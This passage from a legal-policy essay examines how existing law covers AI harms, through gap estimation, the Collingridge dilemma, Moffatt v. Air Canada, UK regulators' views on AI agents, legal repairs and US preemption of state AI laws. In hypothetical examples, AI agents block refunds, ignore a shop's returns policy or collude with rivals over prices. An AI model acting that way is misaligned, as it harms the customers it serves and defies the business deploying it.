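- Both teams test the same law on the same date, so the number of gaps does not change between them.
- They agree on when two findings are the same gap.
- Every gap they report is real.
- Each gap is about equally easy to find.
- The teams work independently, so that finding a gap does not make one team more or less likely to find it than the other.

The last two assumptions are the least realistic. Two teams of lawyers who read the same newspapers will both think of deepfakes and chatbots, and neither may think of software that sets prices for funeral plans. Suppose there were 40 gaps, 20 of them too obscure for either team to consider. The teams could still find 12 and 10 gaps with 6 in common, and the formula would still give 20. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Teams that think alike will also find more of the same gaps, which makes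 their work look more complete. If they had found 8 gaps in common, the estimate would have fallen to 15, only one more than the 14 different gaps they would have found.

Using teams with different backgrounds reduces the problem. One team might consist of lawyers and the other of people who handle complaints, insurance claims or calls to a victims' helpline, with each team starting from a different taxonomy. Two teams that ask the same language model for ideas are hardly independent.

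False gaps, by contrast, raise the estimate. Suppose each team overlooked a law, such as the rule on aggressive selling, and so wrongly counted two gaps that the other team did not find. The corrected estimate would be 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13, instead of 20. The teams should therefore check their findings before calculating the estimate.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a perfect estimate would cover only the gaps that someone could have foreseen at the time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained that society can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

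Leaded petrol is a standard example of late regulation. Companies began selling it in the 1920s, and by the time governments accepted the evidence that it harmed children, refineries and millions of cars depended on it. Britain did not end general sales until the end of 1999.

AI lawmakers have already faced both sides of the dilemma. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft was designed for systems with a definite purpose, so lawmakers had to add the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned the UK government about acting too late. It expected that by the time a British framework was ready in 2024, companies would have built new models into everyday products, and bad practices would be harder to fix.

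A scenario test can reveal some harms earlier, but only those that someone can imagine. The Canadian working group of 2013 foresaw that people would alter intimate photographs, but it did not describe software that could produce a convincing nude from a clothed picture in seconds, because nothing like it existed.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume that they would make mistakes, and to prefer choices whose errors they could discover quickly and correct easily. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Applying his advice to scenario tests means running them again whenever a product or its use changes substantially. A 2022 test of companion chatbots would have dealt mainly with text, and could have missed an assistant that speaks in a dead man's voice and takes payment during the call.

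## Telling a real gap from untested law, and choosing a repair

Some of the gaps on a team's final list will not be real. A law may cover the harm even though nobody has yet sued or prosecuted anyone under it, or lawmakers may have left the harm out on purpose. Neither case calls for the same response as a law that doesn't work as intended.

The way people describe a problem can also make it look like a gap. Crootof and Ard borrow an example from the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who asks his students to imagine that a country has one set of rules for houses and another for boats, and then someone invents the houseboat. People who want new rules will call the houseboat a gap because it is neither a house nor a boat. People who think the old rules are enough will say both sets apply and argue only about which should prevail.

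### Untested, left out or failing

To find out whether a law is merely untested, a lawyer can draft the claim or charge and cite a statute or decided case for each element. If every element has support and only an earlier case about AI is missing, the law probably covers the harm. The elder daughter's claim against the company that imitates her father's voice passes this test, because the rule on aggressive selling does not depend on what the trader sells. The charge in *R v MSK* would have failed, because it relied on a meaning of "recording" that no court had adopted.

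A deliberate omission usually leaves a record, such as an express exemption, a rejected amendment or a judgment explaining why courts refuse a kind of claim. Examples include the AI Act's exemption for personal use and English law's refusal to award damages for grief. Crootof and Ard note that regulators may leave an activity alone to encourage innovation or to save their limited time, and that legislators may draft narrowly to win enough votes. Someone who dislikes a deliberate omission has to win the political argument for changing it.

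But a deliberate omission deserves another look if the reason for it no longer holds. The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires a licence to make guns for sale, but not to make one for personal use. The exemption mattered little when making a working gun at home took skill and cost more than buying one. Now a person with a 3D printer can download a file and print one.

A law fails when it does not achieve its purpose. The test is to state that purpose in one sentence and ask whether it covers a harm that the law's words or elements do not. Crootof and Ard describe a group of experts who considered how the law of war applies to cyberattacks. That law forbids attacks on civilian "objects", and the experts decided that data is not an object because nobody can see or touch it. On this reading, armed forces may wipe out a civilian bank's records even though they may not destroy its branches. The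 reading is defensible, but it defeats the law's purpose of protecting civilians.

### The argument that existing law is enough

Many lawyers think most supposed gaps would disappear under the first of these tests. Crootof and Ard, like Bennett Moses, think most existing law can apply to most new technologies most of the time.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A shop may therefore break the law if its agent ignores the shop's extended returns policy when handling refunds. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may make it compensate customers.

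Comparing the software to an employee works better in consumer law than in vicarious liability. Consumer law regulates how the business treats its customers, so nobody has to ask whether the software did anything wrong.

The CMA also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the regulators for financial services, personal data and communications. In the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), all four agree that AI agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". They give the example of a large retailer whose agent recommends products, applies discounts and arranges refunds:

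- The Information Commissioner's Office could examine how the agent uses personal data, especially if it decides who gets credit.
- The Financial Conduct Authority's rules could apply if the agent recommends store credit or insurance.
- Ofcom could regulate it as a search service if it searches several websites for alternatives.
- The CMA could act if the agent blocked refunds, or colluded with rivals over prices.

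UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade association, identified legal uncertainties in its response to the DRCF's call for views. It recommended that industry and the authorities keep working together to understand them, and did not call for new regulation.

Some scholars go further and would prefer legislatures to hold back. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is, in its own words, "a defense of doing less". The argument runs roughly as follows:

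1. Nobody can reliably forecast how a technology will develop.
2. Early statutes have hidden costs, including biased enforcement and regulators who come to serve the industry they regulate.
3. Existing law is general, stable and adaptable, and judges can develop it gradually by deciding real disputes.
4. Courts should therefore do most of the adapting, and legislatures should not chase each new technology.

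Courts have applied old law to new technology before. In *Norway Plains v Boston and Maine Railroad* (1854), goods burned in a railway depot before their owner collected them. Railways were fairly new, but the Massachusetts court worked out the company's liability from existing rules on carriers and warehouse keepers.

The argument that courts can adapt existing law to AI harms is persuasive for harms that resemble familiar ones and weaker for those that no general rule covers. Judges can develop the law of negligence because earlier judges made it, but they cannot add a new characteristic, such as applying for jobs at night, to a statutory list of protected ones.

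### How a tribunal closed a predicted gap

Before 2024, a lawyer might have predicted a legal gap where a company's chatbot misinforms a customer, because no employee makes the false statement and the chatbot is not a legal person. Earlier decisions involved automated tools that people had programmed in advance, according to *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024).

The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a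 link to a page explaining that policy.

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers recognised it as negligent misrepresentation and went through the five elements:

- **Duty.** Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a customer.
- **False statement.** The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
- **Carelessness.** Air Canada did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.
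- **Reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that the page was accurate and the chatbot was not.
- **Damage.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the website. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. He decided the case under existing doctrine and did not need to know how the chatbot worked.

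The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, has limited weight. It does not bind any court, and legal academic Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms that it never produced. A company with a clear disclaimer and better evidence might have won.

### Law that nobody enforces

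The main objection to the claim that existing law is enough is that unenforced laws protect nobody. Moffatt waited 15 months for about $650 and succeeded partly because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal that can decide small claims on documents alone.

Claims over small losses also do little to deter businesses. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly refuses $50 refunds to 100,000 customers, and the shop keeps $5 million. If one customer in a thousand goes to a tribunal and wins, the shop repays $5,000 and keeps $4,995,000. A regulator that can fine the shop solves this problem because it does not need every customer to complain. The CMA can now decide that a business has broken consumer law without going to court first. But its guidance on AI agents contains only hypothetical examples, so businesses cannot tell from it how often the CMA will use this power.

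The DRCF's paper, which is not a statement of regulatory policy, also identifies practical difficulties. When several agents interact, it may be hard to establish who is responsible for a mistake, and consumers may not know which organisation to contact. Whether online safety law covers an agent's search tool depends on the facts. The regulators leave out broader social and environmental harms because these fall outside their remits. Two weeks later, the DRCF said the challenges of agentic AI were outpacing existing oversight, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). That is compatible with the paper, since a law can apply to AI agents even if regulators struggle to enforce it.

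If nobody could realistically bring a claim, the harm falls into a gap even though the law covers it on paper. Rewriting that law would not help. Victims need a cheaper tribunal, a regulator with the money to investigate, or easier rules of proof. One way to detect the problem is to count the claims a few years after a harm becomes common and, if there are none, ask lawyers and advice centres why.

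Waiting for a test case is also riskier in criminal law. When a civil court applies an old rule to new facts, the first claimant benefits, as Moffatt did. In a criminal court, fair notice favours the accused, so the first victims may see an acquittal. The legislature can then change the offence, as Canada's Parliament did with Bill C-16, but only for later cases. This is a good reason to clarify an offence's doubtful wording before a case tests it.

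### Five repairs compared

Crootof and Ard describe three ways law responds to new technology. Lawyers can extend existing rules by analogy, legislators can write new ones, or both can rethink a whole area of law. Lawyers overwhelmingly prefer to extend existing rules, partly because this is simple and does not require them to agree on what the rules are for.

Analogies can go badly wrong, though. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines. A warship had to get a merchant vessel's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, but a submarine had no room for them. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, though it technically still binds the countries that signed. American courts also extended an old tort, interference with another person's belongings, to spam email. The same reasoning then made useful programs that collect information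 from websites potentially unlawful.

Crootof and Ard advise lawyers to ask which features of a technology matter under a particular rule. A self-driving lorry might count as a "vehicle" under a speed limit but resemble an employee when a court decides whether its owner must pay for a crash.

When legislators write a new rule, they must decide how specific to make it. A town could ban AK-47s from its park, or all guns, or all weapons, or anything that might hurt someone. Narrow rules are clearer, which matters most in criminal law, but they become outdated sooner. The US Audio Home Recording Act was ineffective within six years. Others stay in force too long, such as some American regulations that still require lifts to have or accommodate a human operator.

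Technology-neutral wording lasts longer. American copyright law covers copying "by any method now known or later developed". Rwanda's drone rules set a safety standard, such as stopping within a set number of seconds, and let companies decide how to meet it. But neutral wording can contain hidden assumptions about technology. A rule that lorries must make regular rest stops assumes that the driver needs sleep. Broad wording also gives more power to the people who interpret it. Airbnb has used Section 230, which Congress passed to protect online speech, to challenge restrictions on short-term rentals.

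A general duty of care enforced by a regulator does not require anyone to list harms in advance. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, for example, requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers and avoid foreseeable harm, and it already applies to firms that use AI agents. Canada's Bill C-34 would create a similar duty for chatbot companies. However, companies may not know what the regulator expects until it publishes guidance or penalises someone.

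Easier rules of proof help people who have a right but lack the evidence to enforce it. In *Moffatt*, the passenger said an employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. Air Canada was best placed to know its own fares but provided no evidence, so Rivers assumed the figure was correct. The EU's new product liability rules do something similar on a larger scale.

| Repair | What it catches | What it catches wrongly | How soon it dates |
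|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching old words in court | Harms close to those the rule already covers, including past ones | Harmless conduct that resembles the old wrong | Slowly, but a bad analogy can last for decades |
| A narrow new offence | The known harm, with clear warning | Little at first, but harmless uses as the technology changes | Quickly |
| Technology-neutral wording | The same harm done by newer means | Activities the drafters never considered | Slowly, until a hidden assumption fails |
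| A general duty of care with a regulator | Harms that nobody listed, even without a claimant | Reasonable products, if companies become too cautious | Slowly, if the regulator keeps its guidance current |
| Easier rules of proof | Harms that the law recognises but victims cannot prove | Defendants who did not cause the harm but cannot show it | Very slowly, because the rules need not mention technology |

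The best repair depends on why the law fails. In the Irish example, the younger daughter wants a company to stop selling an imitation of her father's voice. Easier rules of proof would not help, because nobody disputes the facts and she has no claim to prove. A court could not interpret the GDPR to cover her father, because the GDPR protects only living people.

Making it an offence to sell an imitation of a dead person without the family's consent would cover her case, but it would criminalise a service that many grieving people may want. The company could also avoid the offence by selling software that lets customers build the imitation themselves. A general duty might lead a regulator to make the company consider other relatives, though companies would have to guess how to do so. A right for close relatives to object, as in Italy, with exceptions for news and biography, seems the best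 fit. It would apply however the imitation was made, though a court would still have to decide between the sisters.

Lawmakers also need to consider who will push for change if they get a rule wrong. Crootof and Ard note that under a permissive approach, the people a technology harms have to campaign for rules, while under a precautionary one, the people who profit from it have to campaign against them. Companies are usually fewer, richer and better organised than victims. California created lighter rules for ride-hailing companies such as Uber in 2013 after intensive lobbying. Legislators will therefore probably hear about an overly strict rule sooner than an overly weak one, which is a reason to err slightly towards strictness when they are unsure.

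### Built-in review dates

A legislature can also plan for its mistakes by setting a date to reconsider a law. Under a sunset clause, the law expires on that date unless legislators renew it. A review clause requires them to reconsider the law but leaves it in force in the meantime.

The difference between a sunset clause and a review clause matters if the legislature is deadlocked or busy. If an offence of making fake nudes had a five-year sunset clause and an election interrupted its renewal, people could make the images legally until the new legislature acted. A review clause is safer for laws that protect people from a known harm, because the law stays in force if the review is late. A sunset clause suits an experimental burden on companies, such as a new reporting form that may prove useless.

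Crootof and Ard credit the law professor Paul Ohm with observing that technology-specific laws have a natural sunset, because they stop mattering when people move on to other technology. A law that covers only telephones, for example, will not govern the internet. Lawmakers therefore don't have to choose an arbitrary expiry date, but the protection may disappear while the harm continues in a new form.

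Lawmakers can also review the exceptions to a law instead of the whole law. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and every three years officials consider requests for exemptions. By 2021 they had exempted fourteen classes of works. Scholars have criticised the process, but it lets officials adjust a broad ban without a new statute.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

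In the United States, Congress could reopen gaps that states have closed, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Much of the law that covers AI harms comes from the states, including California's companion chatbot statute and Texas's ban on producing sexual deepfakes. If Congress overrode such laws without replacing them, no specific rule would cover those harms again.

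Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws in the past year was a statute. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

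In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI act as overridden where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to override state law, an objection its director, Alan Butler, had already made to the president's order. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department against the original act. States may therefore retreat even if the federal government's legal theory is wrong.

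Congress can override state laws, and the technology industry wants it to. The Computer & Communications Industry Association favours a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies reasonably complain that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

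The proposals have since become narrower. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the override applied to laws on AI development. After three years, the states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted again.

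Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, protections for children, and state rules for businesses and people who use AI. Negligence claims like Megan Garcia's against Character Technologies should therefore survive, as should laws against making deepfakes. California's SB 53 might also survive, because it is already in force and the bill bars only "new" obligations. The bill's effect on a chatbot company that builds its own model is less clear, because the company is both the developer and the business using the model. If courts read "developer" broadly, the bill could block some state rules for chatbots.

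Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Any that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House controlled by Democrats.

On 19 November Trahan proposed amending the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum standard, so that states could keep or pass stronger laws. This would remove most of the risk of reopening gaps, but someone would have to decide which law is stronger. Suppose the federal act required companies to report deaths within 72 hours, while a state allowed 15 days but also required reports of near misses. The state law would cover more incidents but have a later deadline, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting near misses could argue in court that the federal act had replaced the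 state law.
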